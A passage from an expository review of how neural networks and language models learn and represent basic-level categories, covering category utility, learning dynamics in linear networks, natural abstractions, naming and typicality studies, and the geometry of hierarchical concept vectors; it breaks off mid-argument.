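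Corter and Gluck encountered this weakness when they applied the formula to attributes people had listed for fruit, furniture and musical instruments. At first, category utility was highest for all nine basic categories. However, each superordinate category was also the whole population, so learning that something was a fruit could not help the guesser, and "fruit" scored zero by construction. They then added an artificial category that shared no attributes with the original. With this addition, only five of the nine basic categories scored highest, and all three fruits scored below "fruit". When they let the artificial category share two of fruit's attributes, apple and peach scored highest again but grapes did not. Collocation did worse throughout, and on average it scored the superordinate level highest in all three taxonomies.

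Experiments with invented categories are better evidence, because they remove the advantage that short, common and early-learned words give to "dog" and "chair". Murphy and Smith taught people names for made-up tools at three levels. People took an average of 879 milliseconds to confirm a broad name, 678 for a middle one and 723 for a narrow one. Category utility was highest at the middle level (0.47), but it was almost the same at the broad level (0.31) and the narrow level (0.30), even though people confirmed narrow names 156 milliseconds faster than broad ones. Hoffmann and Ziessler designed three sets of drawings so that a different level would be easiest in each. Category utility was highest at the intended level in two sets, and tied between that level and the next one down in the third. A variant that also counts what people learn from hearing that something is *not* in the category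 ordered the levels correctly in all three.

The formula fits experts less well. Tanaka and Taylor's birdwatchers listed almost as many new attributes for a species as for birds in general, and usually named the species. Yet if each basic category and each kind in the toy world has three attributes of its own, the basic level still scores much higher, at 0.97 to 0.67. Experts may differ partly because they compare things within a smaller population. If the toy world contained only its four animals, "beagle" would score higher than "dog" above 6 distinguishing attributes per kind, compared with 22 in the full toy world. Gluck and Corter saw this dependence on context as an advantage of their measure. The level a network favours should therefore depend on the mixture of its training data, and a model trained mostly on pictures of dogs could favour breeds as its basic level.

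Corter and Gluck also warned against using category utility as a theory of learning. The measure gives every attribute equal weight, however noticeable, and does not directly account for correlations between attributes. Some programs search for groupings with high category utility, beginning with Fisher's COBWEB in 1987. Ordinary neural networks instead learn by reducing prediction error, which does not involve calculating category utility.

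### Why networks learn broad distinctions first

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, worked out what reducing prediction error favours in a network simple enough to solve exactly. The input $\mathbf{x}$ identifies an item, such as a canary, and the network predicts the item's attributes by multiplying by two weight matrices, $\hat{\mathbf{y}} = W_2 W_1 \mathbf{x}$. There is no non-linear step, so a single matrix could compute anything this network can, but the second layer changes how the network learns.

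Training depends on the correlations between items and attributes. Saxe and colleagues put these in a matrix $\Sigma$ and split it into separate patterns with a standard technique, the singular value decomposition:

$$\Sigma = \sum_{\alpha} s_\alpha\, \mathbf{u}_\alpha \mathbf{v}_\alpha^{T}$$

Each term is typically one distinction among the items. The vector $\mathbf{v}_\alpha$ gives every item a position on the distinction, $\mathbf{u}_\alpha$ shows which attributes go with each side, and the singular value $s_\alpha$ measures how strong the pattern is in the data. In a data set of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, one distinction puts the animals on the positive side and the plants on the negative side, and the attribute "can move" goes with the animals. An item's position also measures its typicality, since the most typical birds lie furthest towards the bird end of a bird–fish distinction.

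If the starting weights are small and random and the inputs are uncorrelated, the network learns each distinction almost independently of the others. Let $c$ and $d$ be the strengths with which the first and second layers carry a given distinction. Small training steps then change them according to

$$\tau\frac{dc}{dt} = d\,(s - cd), \qquad \tau\frac{dd}{dt} = c\,(s - cd)$$

where $\tau$ is a time constant that shrinks as the learning rate grows. The bracket is the part of the distinction that the network has not yet learned. The factor in front of it appears because each layer can learn only through the other. The first layer receives its error signal through the second, and the second receives its input from the first. The two strengths start out roughly equal and stay so, which means that their product $a = cd$ follows a single equation:

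$$\tau\frac{da}{dt} = 2a\,(s - a)$$

At first $a$ is tiny and hardly grows. It then rises quickly and levels off at $s$. The time it takes to go from a small value $\varepsilon$ to within $\varepsilon$ of $s$ is approximately

$$t \approx \frac{\tau}{s}\ln\frac{s}{\varepsilon}$$

A distinction with twice the singular value $s$ takes half as long to learn, apart from the effect of the slowly changing logarithm. A network with only one matrix learns a distinction in time $\tau\ln(s/\varepsilon)$. Because this time isn't divided by $s$, the network learns all its distinctions at nearly the same time.

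Broad distinctions come first in the toy world because they have the largest singular values. For a split between two sibling categories in a regular tree, Saxe and colleagues showed that $s^2$ is proportional to an item's total similarity to its own category, itself included, minus its total similarity to the sibling category. The number of shared attributes can serve as the similarity. A beagle shares five attributes with itself, four with a poodle, one with each kind of cat and none with any furniture:

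$$\text{animal or furniture:}\quad (5+4+1+1) - 0 = 11$$
$$\text{dog or cat:}\quad (5+4) - (1+1) = 7$$
$$\text{beagle or poodle:}\quad 5 - 4 = 1$$

If we take square roots and ignore the logarithm, the network needs about 1.25 times as long to separate dogs from cats as to separate animals from furniture, and 3.3 times as long to separate beagles from poodles. So the network learns the distinction between animals and furniture first, even though "dog" is the most useful category in the same small world.

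Saxe and colleagues proved that learning follows the same order, from broad distinctions to fine ones, on data from a simple model of evolution in which attributes pass down a branching tree and occasionally flip. In earlier simulations, a non-linear network also separated animals from plants first, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally individual kinds. The exact solution does not apply to a network that has already learned a lot when training starts, so it does not directly predict what happens when developers give a finished language model further training.

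The stage of training also affects how far the network extends a new fact. Suppose it learns that beagles have a new attribute, and only the weights from the hidden layer to that attribute change. If $\mathbf{h}_i$ is the hidden representation of beagles and $\mathbf{h}_j$ that of another kind, the network predicts the attribute for the other kind with strength $\mathbf{h}_i\cdot\mathbf{h}_j / \lVert\mathbf{h}_i\rVert^2$. When a toy network can tell only animals from furniture, the strength is 1 for poodles and both kinds of cat. Once it can tell dogs from cats, the strength remains 1 for poodles but falls to 0.11 for cats. At the end of training, it is 0.50 for poodles and 0.08 for cats. This network generalises mainly within the basic category, although nothing in its training favoured that level.

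### Coherence, size and the basic level

The network in the toy world learns every distinction at every level if it has enough training and hidden neurons. Too much noise or too few neurons can keep it from learning a category.

Saxe and colleagues analysed noise in data with $N_o$ objects and $N_f$ attributes. A category in these data consists of $K_o$ objects and $K_f$ attributes that tend to occur in them. The attributes occur with probability $p$ inside the category and $q$ elsewhere. Whether the network can find the category depends on a single number, the category's coherence:

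$$C = \frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)}\cdot\frac{K_o K_f}{\sqrt{N_o N_f}}$$

If $C$ is 1 or less, the network does not learn the category. With 1,000 objects, 1,600 attributes and a first factor of 1, the product $K_oK_f$ has to exceed about 1,265. A category of 40 objects with 40 attributes exceeds this, with a product of 1,600. A category such as "blue things", with only one shared attribute, would need more members than there are objects. This makes precise the intuition that dogs form a better category than blue things. The informal version is circular, because a learner must know the members to find the important attributes and the reverse, but the network avoids this by finding both together.

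The effect of size follows from a known property of the singular value decomposition. A linear network with $k$ hidden neurons minimises squared error by keeping the $k$ strongest patterns. The toy world has eight patterns. One treats all kinds alike and one makes the broad split, with squared singular values of 11 each. Two make the middle splits, with 7 each, and four make the narrow splits, with 1 each. Two neurons can therefore capture 22 of the 40 units of squared signal, or 55 per cent. Four capture 90 per cent, and the last 10 per cent takes four more. With four neurons, the network represents dogs, cats, chairs and lamps but cannot tell a beagle from a poodle. As in the attribute lists that students wrote for Rosch and colleagues, the gain is large down to the basic level and small below it. Limited size may therefore be a better reason than the order of learning to expect basic-level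 representations in a network, though other pressures, such as a sparsity penalty, can change the result.

Saxe and colleagues gave a different explanation of how the basic level can be favoured. They defined a category's coherence in a hierarchy by its singular value, which in an ordinary tree is always largest at the broadest level. The basic level can have a larger value when sibling basic categories have negative similarity, meaning that their attributes are opposite, not just different. If the similarity between dogs and cats in the toy world were −1 instead of 1, the broad split would score 5 + 4 − 2 = 7 and the middle split 5 + 4 + 2 = 11. The network would then separate dogs from cats before it separated animals from furniture.

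This condition is very hard to meet. In any regularly branching tree, their formula favours the middle level over the broad one only if members of different basic categories within a superordinate are less alike than members of different superordinates. Dogs would have to resemble cats less than they resemble chairs. This could be true for a few attributes that matter in a particular task, but it seems implausible for everyday categories in general. Saxe and colleagues' other suggestions seem more plausible. Most evidence for the basic level comes from naming, which children do after they have learned some broad distinctions, and people may also favour basic names because they hear them more often. Corter and Gluck, by contrast, thought that the names became common because the categories were useful.

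Singular values also depend on the whole data set. In their four-item example, Saxe and colleagues added one attribute, roughly "brightly coloured", to the canary and the rose. The division between animals and plants barely changed, but the finer distinctions now grouped the canary with the rose and the salmon with the oak, even though the attributes of the salmon and the oak were the same as before. Two networks could therefore learn the same broad categories but different narrow ones if only one training set included colour.

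### Natural abstractions

A more ambitious theory is that the world largely determines which concepts any capable learner will find. Wentworth (2021) called this the natural abstraction hypothesis in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*. The idea is that most details of a physical system have no effect on things far away, and a short summary contains all the details that do. For example, an experimenter has to control only about a dozen variables out of billions to make a sled run at a consistent speed. Wentworth divided the hypothesis into three claims: such short summaries exist for most physical systems, they are the concepts people use, and a wide range of other learners will find them too. If all three are true, people trying to align AI systems could expect them to share most human concepts.

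Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turned part of this into a theorem. They consider two agents who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may explain the connection between them differently. Each agent's explanation uses a latent variable $\Lambda$, something the agent infers instead of observing (not a unit of a sparse autoencoder). A latent is natural if it meets two conditions:

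$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda) \qquad \text{(mediation)}$$
$$H(\Lambda \mid X_1) = H(\Lambda \mid X_2) = 0 \qquad \text{(redundancy)}$$

Mediation means that once $\Lambda$ is known, knowing one part doesn't help predict the other. Redundancy means that either part alone is enough to work out $\Lambda$, leaving no uncertainty $H$ about it. The temperature of a gas approximately meets both conditions for two well-separated regions. It can be worked out from either region, and once it is known, the positions and speeds of the molecules in one region are almost no help in predicting those in the other.

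The central theorem is that any variable that satisfies mediation determines any variable that satisfies redundancy. This is because all the information that $X_1$ and $X_2$ share must pass through the first variable, and the second contains only shared information. If one agent has a natural latent, that latent is therefore a function of whatever variable the other agent uses to explain the connection between $X_1$ and $X_2$. Redundancy is also necessary to guarantee that the first agent's concept translates. The other agent could use $X_1$ or $X_2$ as its latent variable, so each must determine the concept on its own. The result still holds with small errors in both conditions. For two batches of 1,000 flips of a coin of unknown bias, Wentworth and Lorell calculated that the bias determines the median of a batch to within about 0.12 bits.

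Several objections concern how often the theorem applies. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that natural latents don't always exist. An exact one must be computable with certainty from either part and account for everything the parts have in common. Human categories with disputed members, such as furniture, will rarely meet that standard. The agents must also make the same predictions. A commenter in the online discussion of *Natural latents* noted that some of the theorems can fail if the agents agree only approximately, and people and language models don't agree exactly.

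Another objection is that the same phenomenon may have more than one useful set of concepts. A commenter on *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* argued that the success of science shows that short summaries work, but not that each phenomenon has only one good summary. The commenter added that competing scientific schools suggest there can be several. Wentworth and Lorell cite evidence that neural networks already share many concepts with people and with each other. But these networks learned from text and photographs that people made, so the similarity could come from the data as much as from the structure of the world.

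Even where natural latents exist, their level depends on how things are sampled, so they do not by themselves favour one level. In the toy world, suppose someone chooses one of the four basic categories at random and then draws two things from it independently. The basic category is then an exact natural latent. If it is "dog", either thing alone reveals this, and once it is known, learning that the first thing is a beagle gives no further information about the second. The kind fails redundancy, because one thing may be a beagle and the other a poodle. The superordinate category fails mediation, because even when both things are known to be animals, learning that the first is a dog reveals that the second is too. If the person instead starts by choosing a kind or a superordinate category and draws both things from it, that becomes the natural latent.

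The level of a learner's concepts therefore depends on which parts of the world it compares. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the agents have already agreed on how to divide their observations. Wentworth likewise says only that one can pick parts of the world whose summaries are short. If a person and a network compare the same parts, the theorem can explain why both have the concept "dog", but it explains "beagle" and "animal" equally well. A learner needs some further reason to favour one of the three, such as too little room to represent them all or a task in which one comparison comes up more often than the others.

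## How models name and grade things

Learning to predict human writing should by itself push a model toward the middle level, because writers mostly use basic-level names. This is easy to test with vision–language models, which take in pictures and text and answer in words. Researchers can show one a photograph of a beagle and see which name it gives, much as Rosch and colleagues did with students.

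### Basic-level names for pictures

Sawyer and colleagues ran this test on two open models, Llama 3.2 Vision (11 billion weights) and Molmo 7B-D (7 billion). They drew 50 images from each of the 565 categories in ecoset, a collection of about 1.5 million images. The prompt was "Describe the main subject in this image in minimal words". Without the request for brevity, the models wrote long descriptions that mixed levels, such as one that began with a "passenger plane" and then called it a plane. They counted an answer as basic if it contained ecoset's name for the category.

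By this count, Llama used the basic name for 60 per cent of the 28,250 pictures and Molmo for 52 per cent. Sawyer and colleagues treated anything above 50 per cent as a human-like preference, reasoning that people use the basic name most. That threshold is hard to justify. With three levels to choose from, the most common name could account for well under half of the answers. The 50 per cent threshold is also far below the rate for the students in 1976, who wrote the basic name about 99 per cent of the time.

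The scoring also makes a direct comparison with the students unreliable. Sawyer and colleagues assumed that every answer without ecoset's word was superordinate or subordinate, but some might be synonyms or mistakes. The narrower answer "kitchen chair", meanwhile, would count as basic because it contains "chair". *Taxonomy-Aware Evaluation of Vision–Language Models* (Snæbjarnarson, Du and colleagues, 2025) proposes a better method, which matches each free answer to a place in a taxonomy and gives partial credit for broader answers that are still correct, such as "conifer" for a Norway spruce. Such scoring could show whether the other 40 per cent of Llama's answers were too broad, too narrow or wrong.

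A model might also say "dog" because it can't identify the breed. Rosch and colleagues had checked that their students knew most of the narrower names, so the students' use of "dog" was a choice. Sawyer and colleagues made no such check. One would be useful because *The LLM Bottleneck* (2026) argues that open vision–language models struggle to recognise things at several levels of a hierarchy, and attributes this to their language component.

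Both models used basic names slightly more often for living things than for non-living ones: 63 against 59 per cent for Llama and 54 against 51 per cent for Molmo, calculated from the published counts. Sawyer and colleagues considered this humanlike because they read Rosch and colleagues as showing that people use subordinate names more readily for artefacts. But nearly all the students' answers in the naming experiment were basic, which leaves almost no room for such a difference.

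The statistics also overstate the difference. Sawyer and colleagues report z scores of 38 and 30, but the standard formula gives about 7 and 4 from their counts. A z score measures how large a difference is relative to the variation expected from chance. Even the lower scores are probably too high, because the formula treats 50 pictures of anchors as 50 independent tests, and a model that calls one of them an "anchor" will probably use the same word for most of the others.

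### What an expert prompt changes

Sawyer and colleagues then looked for the shift that Tanaka and Taylor had found in birdwatchers. A second prompt told the model to name the kind of expert who deals with the pictured object, say that it was one, and briefly describe the object in that role. The share of basic names fell from 60 to 54 per cent for Llama and from 52 to 49 per cent for Molmo. Llama's gap between living and non-living things widened to 60 against 51 per cent. Molmo's shrank to half a percentage point, at 48.9 against 49.4 per cent, though the paper reports this difference as statistically significant.

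These results show that basic names became rarer, but not that narrower names replaced them. Part of the drop may come from the limit on answer length. Sawyer and colleagues stopped every answer after 30 tokens (words or pieces of words), even when the model had to use some of them to introduce itself, so some answers may have ended before naming the object. In the one expert answer they print, Llama or Molmo calls itself a "Marinier" and then describes "a black anchor with a yellow rope", which still counts as basic.

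The first version of the paper, from March 2025, presents the fall in basic-level names as definitive proof that the human expertise effect carries over to models. A thesis version from the same year is more careful about what the models gain. In it, Sawyer and colleagues add a test in which the models answer questions about pictures. Accuracy improved with the ordinary prompt, which produced more basic names, but not with the expert prompt when it moved the models away from the basic level. Text-only models show much the same thing. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert* describes a test of six language models on graduate-level questions in science, engineering and law, in which expert personas gave no consistent improvement and sometimes made the answers worse. A prompt can immediately change a model's vocabulary without teaching it to distinguish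 anything new, whereas a birdwatcher says "robin" after years of learning to tell robins from other birds.

An older experiment gives better evidence about the direction of the change. Leong and Lake's *Prompting invokes expert-like downward shifts in multimodal models' conceptual hierarchies* (2024) tested GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, and LLaVA, an open model. Each model was given the expert persona in its system prompt, the text that sets a model's role before a conversation starts, and then named objects. GPT-4V moved to narrower names in the expert's own field, but LLaVA did not. When the persona was a bird expert, GPT-4V also used more basic-level names for dogs than it did with no persona.

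Leong and Lake concluded that GPT-4V by default has a middling level of expertise rather than a novice's, and that a prompt can raise it in one field and lower it in another. One would expect this of a model trained on text from both experts and casual writers, such as kennel clubs and ordinary dog lovers. Such a model may therefore have no single naming level to compare with the human one, because the level depends on the kind of speaker the prompt suggests.

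### Kinds of dog and kinds of orchid

A model shown a picture of a beagle can stay at the basic level and call it a dog. For *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge*, Pedrotti and colleagues required people to give more specific answers. They gave 365 Italian speakers basic-level words such as *cane* (dog) and asked them to name as many kinds of each as they could. Each person received 15 or 16 of the 187 words. People produced 24,659 answers, of which 1,696 came from at least a tenth of those who had seen the word. Pasta and dogs each had 31 of these common answers, and sunflowers had one.

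Eight open models then did the same task, five times per word. Pedrotti and colleagues first checked whether each answer occurred in a large collection of Italian web text. Between 53 and 82 per cent did, depending on the model. The rest were often phrases built on a familiar pattern. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, followed real names like "red fir" with "white Scotch fir", which doesn't exist. It also listed dressers by where they might be put, such as "hallway dresser". Such phrases make sense, but they are not categories that Italian speakers already have.

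The study then compared the five answers that came most readily to people with each model's top five. How readily an answer comes depends on how many people give it and how early in their lists. The overlap was small, at 24 per cent for the best model. The table gives this overlap, the share of real phrases, and accuracy on another task, picking the right category for a list of its members.

| Model | Phrases found in Italian text (%) | Overlap with people's top five (%) | Correct basic category (%) | Correct superordinate category (%) |
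|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67 | 14 | 84 | 52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62 | 20 | 96 | 63 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82 | 21 | 95 | 64 |
| Mistral 7B | 53 | 13 | 89 | 59 |
| Nemo 12B | 69 | 24 | 95 | 46 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 74 | 19 | 98 | 57 |
| LLaVA 7B (vision) | 57 | 15 | 93 | 59 |
| Idefics2 8B (vision) | 69 | 10 | 94 | 38 |

Low overlap partly reflects which examples people happen to think of. For dogs, people most readily gave labrador, German shepherd, dachshund, chihuahua and golden retriever. Nemo gave three of these plus beagle and Siberian husky, and that difference hardly suggests a poor understanding of dogs. The human standard is also unstable, since ranking the same answers only by how many people gave them changed the top answer for 23 per cent of the words. In some cases models also give more correct examples than people do, as when Llama 3.1 70B listed 26 real kinds of orchid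 and people listed five.

In the category task, Pedrotti and colleagues gave each model up to ten of the kinds people had listed, followed by "are types of" and the name of a category. They counted the name that made the whole sentence least surprising to the model as its choice. All eight models did far better at the basic level, even though they had 187 basic categories to choose from and only 12 superordinate ones. The wording contributed to this advantage. The Italian for a Christmas tree is *abete di Natale*, or "Christmas fir", so the answer "fir" is already in the list. Italian writers also presumably mention kinds of fir alongside the word "fir" more often than alongside the word "plant". The result shows that the models link narrow names to basic ones more firmly than to broad ones, but not that they sort the things themselves at the basic level.

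### Robins and penguins

Typicality tests measure whether a model also ranks the members of a category as people do. Pedrotti and colleagues tested this below the basic level with pairs of sentences such as "a glass tumbler is a type of glass" and "a shot glass is a type of glass". The first sentence named the kind people had thought of most readily, and the second the kind they had thought of least readily. A model was right if it rated the first sentence as more probable, so guessing would give 50 per cent. Llama 3.1 70B got 73 per cent for words for which people gave few common answers, but only 61 per cent for words with more than ten. Several smaller models were at or below chance on the second group. All the models did better when one kind was much more familiar to people than the other, so they are at least sensitive to large differences.

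Most other research concerns superordinate categories, and the results vary with the method. Pedrotti and colleagues report that Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2021) gave models sentences such as "football is a sport" and found correlations of 0.24 to 0.41 with human typicality ratings. Heyman and Heyman (2024) asked ChatGPT for ratings directly and found higher correlations, of 0.60 to 0.64. *How Well Do Deep Learning Models Capture Human Concepts?* (Vemuri et al., 2024) compared many language and vision models with human ratings for 27 categories. The language models matched the ratings better, so a model can apparently learn from text alone that robins are more typical birds than penguins.

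Shani and colleagues compared models with the human typicality ratings that psychologists rely on. The ratings cover 1,049 items: 48 in eight categories from Rosch (1973), 552 in ten categories from Rosch (1975), and 449 in 18 categories from McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978). They scored an item's typicality in each model by how closely the direction of its embedding matched that of its category's name, for instance "robin" and "bird". For most decoder models, the next-word predictors behind chatbots, these scores had a correlation below 0.15 with the human ratings. The correlation reached 0.38 for BERT, an older encoder model that learns by filling in missing words, and was in the same range for the still older word embeddings Word2Vec and GloVe.

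The models ranked in a similar order on the broad categories. BERT-large, with 340 million weights, scored 0.60 for agreement with the human categories, matching or beating models a hundred times its size. So separating furniture from fruit takes little more than a record of which words appear in similar contexts. Larger models don't seem to lose this knowledge, but they may store it in a form that simple comparisons of embeddings miss. The layers that separated the categories best did worse on typicality than the input embeddings.

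A model with low correlations in its embeddings may still give human-like answers to direct questions. ChatGPT's score of over 0.6 came from different items and a different model, but it suggests that asking a model directly gives better results. Shani and colleagues could not test closed models such as GPT-5 or Claude because they needed access to embeddings.

### Compression against lost detail

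Shani and colleagues also proposed an explanation for the difference, which is that models compress their concepts more than people do. They measured how well a set of categories balances simplicity against detail. With $N$ items, $n_c$ items in category $c$, an embedding $\mathbf{e}_i$ for each item and an average embedding $\bar{\mathbf{e}}_c$ for each category, the measure is

$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\log_2 N - \frac{1}{N}\sum_c n_c \log_2 n_c}_{\text{complexity}} \;+\; \beta\,\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_c\sum_{i \in c}\lVert \mathbf{e}_i - \bar{\mathbf{e}}_c\rVert^2}_{\text{distortion}}$$

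Complexity is the number of bits that an item's category reveals about which item it is, so many small categories are more complex than a few large ones. Distortion is the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its category, which measures the detail lost by treating every member as average. The total score is complexity plus $\beta$ times distortion, and lower is better. Shani and colleagues set $\beta$ to 1.

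The toy world of eight kinds shows how the measure can favour one level. The totals below assume that each kind's embedding is a list of 22 numbers, with a 1 for each attribute the kind has and a 0 for each it lacks.

| Division of the eight kinds | Complexity | Distortion | $\mathcal{L}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group | 0 | 3.63 | 3.63 |
| Animals and furniture | 1 | 2.25 | 3.25 |
| Dogs, cats, chairs and lamps | 2 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
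| Eight separate kinds | 3 | 0 | 3.00 |

The basic level is best, as it was with category utility, but this result depends on the scale of the embeddings. If every 1 becomes a 2, distortion is four times as large and the eight separate kinds are best. If every 1 becomes a ½, a single group containing everything is best. A preference for compression therefore favours the basic level only when lost detail counts for neither too much nor too little.

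When Shani and colleagues applied the measure to real embeddings, clusters computed from the models' own embeddings always scored better than the human categories. They concluded that models are geared towards statistical efficiency, while human concepts keep "inefficient" detail that helps with flexible reasoning. However, the comparison favoured the clusters, which were made with k-means, a method for minimizing the total squared distance to the cluster centres. That distance is the measure's distortion term. People drew up their categories without any knowledge of the embeddings, so the clusters should score better whether or not models compress more than people. The scores also didn't predict how well a model did on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

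Shani and colleagues also followed one model, OLMo-7B, through 57 stages of training. Its agreement with the human categories rose from almost nothing to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 steps, then improved only slowly. This fits Saxe and colleagues' theory, which predicts that networks learn broad categories early. But the study sorted all the items at one level, so it can't show whether finer distinctions came later.

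### Ratings from newer models

Tests published in 2026 suggest that models' judgments have become more like people's in some respects. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) compared how five models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, and 20 people rated 766 words on ten dimensions of meaning. The larger models' ratings had a more human-like structure, but model size accounted for only about 16 per cent of the variation in similarity, and five models are weak evidence of a trend.

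*Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) concerns generics, general statements such as "birds fly". In it, models estimated category validity and cue validity, the two probabilities from the theories of the basic level. Across 64 statements, individual models' estimates correlated with people's at 0.38 to 0.85 for category validity and 0.34 to 0.77 for cue validity. A researcher could therefore use a model's estimates to calculate the category utility of "animal", "dog" and "beagle", and check whether the model prefers the name that scores highest.

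Models' judgments about events are less like people's. *Hey, guess what* (2026) compared people's judgments of whether events were typical with those of 28 combinations of model and prompt, using a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance and 1 when perfect. Only GPT-5.4 with reasoning on exceeded 0.4 on both typical and atypical events, scoring 0.43 and 0.51. Typical events aren't the same as typical birds, but the result gives reason not to assume that a stronger model shares people's sense of what is normal.

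### The effect of common words

Word frequency is a simpler explanation that could account for much of the naming evidence. "Dog" is a more common word than "beagle", so a model biased toward common words would output "dog" even if it had no special category for dogs. Ecoset can't rule this out, because its compilers chose the categories partly by how often people use their names. Typicality tests based on surprise have a similar weakness, since "a robin is a bird" may get a lower surprise score than "a penguin is a bird" just because the training data contained more sentences like the first.

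Word frequency can't fully explain the models' answers. Five of the eight models in the Italian study had "bulldog" among the five kinds of dog they produced most readily, although "chihuahua" and "dalmatian" are more frequent in Italian text. Penguins would provide a sharper test, because people recognise a penguin as a penguin first, even though "bird" is the more common word. A general preference for common words predicts that a model will answer "bird" instead. But a model could also answer "penguin" by imitating the many captions it has seen that use the word.

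Murphy and Smith's made-up tools avoided this problem in experiments on people. The equivalent for a model would be to teach it invented names at every level, equally often, and see which it learns and uses most reliably. Any advantage for the middle-level names would then have to come from the tools' attributes. Without such a test, it remains possible that models favor the human level only because people use its names most often. If Corter and Gluck are right that basic names became common because their categories are useful, a model that only copies word frequencies will match people on dogs and chairs, but could miss the useful level for a new kind of machine that nobody has named yet.

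The names a model gives also depend on parts of it that have little to do with how it groups what it sees. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that models matched people's names for the most typical colours but used 21 common terms overall, compared with the 11 basic terms found in studies of people. Some models kept to the core terms, while others added words for lighter and darker shades. The same colour could get a different name on a different object, and the choice of language model affected the names independently of the visual processing. Two models could therefore represent a beagle in the same way, yet one could call it a beagle and the other a dog.

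## Whether representations are arranged as a taxonomy

Researchers can compare the activations that different words and pictures produce, instead of relying on the words a model chooses. The distances between activations could follow a taxonomy, with more closely related concepts lying closer together. Their directions could follow it too, if the direction for "dog" were systematically related to the direction for "animal". The best-known theory of the directions also predicts the distances.

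### Right angles between levels

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, start from the last step of a language model's computation. The final layer turns the text so far into a vector $\boldsymbol{\ell}$. Every word $y$ in the vocabulary has a fixed vector $\mathbf{g}(y)$, its unembedding, and the model gives a word a higher probability when the two vectors point the same way:

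$$P(y \mid \boldsymbol{\ell}) \propto \exp\big(\boldsymbol{\ell}\cdot\mathbf{g}(y)\big)$$

Adding a vector $\mathbf{v}$ to $\boldsymbol{\ell}$ therefore changes the log-odds between two words by $\mathbf{v}\cdot(\mathbf{g}(y_1)-\mathbf{g}(y_0))$, regardless of the text. Park and colleagues use this to define a concept's vector. Adding the vector for "animal" should make animal words more likely relative to other words without changing the odds between "dog" and "trout". Otherwise it would be partly a vector for dogs or for trout. All animal words must then have the same dot product with the animal vector, and with a suitable choice of origin all other words have a dot product of zero. A vector that met this definition exactly could not represent typicality, because "penguin" and "robin" would have the same dot product with the bird vector. Park and colleagues expect trained models to fit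 the definition only approximately, with the words' dot products scattered around the common value.

The same requirement links the levels. The difference between the dog vector and the animal vector separates dogs from other animals, and adding the animal vector must not affect that contrast. Park and colleagues prove that the two are then perpendicular:

$$\boldsymbol{\ell}_{\text{animal}}\cdot(\boldsymbol{\ell}_{\text{dog}}-\boldsymbol{\ell}_{\text{animal}}) = 0$$

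The step from "dog" to "beagle" is in turn perpendicular to the step from "animal" to "dog", so the beagle vector is a sum of perpendicular parts: one for animals, one for what sets dogs apart from other animals, and one for what sets beagles apart from other dogs. If every part had length one and the parts of different branches were also perpendicular, which the theory does not require, the cosine of the angle between "beagle" and "poodle" would be 2/3, because they share two of their three parts. It would be 1/3 for "beagle" and "trout" and zero for "beagle" and "kitchen chair". Right angles between levels would then also produce distances that follow the taxonomy.

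The vectors for sibling categories such as mammal, bird and fish form a simplex, which is a triangle for three categories and a tetrahedron for four. If the three vectors lay on one line, moving along it could not make fish more likely without also changing the odds between mammal and bird. The proof that the vectors form a simplex assumes that the model can produce any combination of probabilities for the siblings.

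All of this depends on how one measures angles, because the right angles disappear unless one rescales the unembeddings. Park and colleagues first "whiten" the unembeddings, which means shifting and rescaling them so that the vocabulary spreads out equally in every direction. A compensating change to $\boldsymbol{\ell}$ leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

### The WordNet test

To test the theory, Park and colleagues used WordNet, a database that groups English words into categories and subcategories. They kept 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories, each with at least 50 words in the vocabulary of the language model Gemma 2B. For each category they estimated a vector from 70 per cent of its words, choosing a direction along which those words had nearly the same value. On a scale where members should score 1 and other words 0, the held-out members averaged close to 1 and random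 words close to 0. Across the noun hierarchy, the cosine between a parent category's vector and the difference between the child's and parent's vectors was also close to zero. The results for verbs and for Llama 3 8B were similar.

They also calculated how adding a vector would change the model's output. Adding the vector from "plant" to "animal" raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.1 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 170. It changed the log-odds between mammal and reptile words by only −0.06 on average, but the standard deviation was 1.2, so the odds for many individual pairs still changed by a factor of about three. The levels are therefore separate on average across a category, but much less exactly so for single words.

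WordNet is also an awkward substitute for the levels people use. Its subdivisions of "animal" include "chordate" and "aquatic vertebrate", and for their illustrations Park and colleagues replaced them with ChatGPT-generated lists of mammals, birds, fish and other groups. They show 15 WordNet categories under "animal", with "carnivore" and "odd-toed ungulate" among the narrowest. "Dog" does not appear, partly because a category had to contain at least 50 words. For mammals, the test therefore provides little evidence about the level that people favour, and none about the step from "dog" to "beagle".

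### The same geometry in nonsense categories

*The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, a short online post, applied the same code to lists that form no taxonomy. One set contained emotions, and another grouped random words into categories, such as one containing "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly". Both produced similar right angles, and the nonsense categories also formed simplices. In a longer version, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues found the same patterns after replacing Gemma's unembeddings with random, untrained ones.

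They gave two reasons. The first is that two random vectors in a high-dimensional space are usually nearly perpendicular. In $n$ dimensions, the cosine between them has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is about 0.02 for Gemma's 2,048 dimensions. The second is that, for similar reasons, a few random points in such a space nearly always form a simplex.

The other reason is that whitening pushes the words' vectors apart. If there were at least as many dimensions as words, it could make all of them exactly perpendicular, and any invented hierarchy would then pass the test. Take "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly" as perpendicular vectors $\mathbf{t}$, $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{j}$ of length one. Let the parent be their average and let the only member of the child be "toaster":

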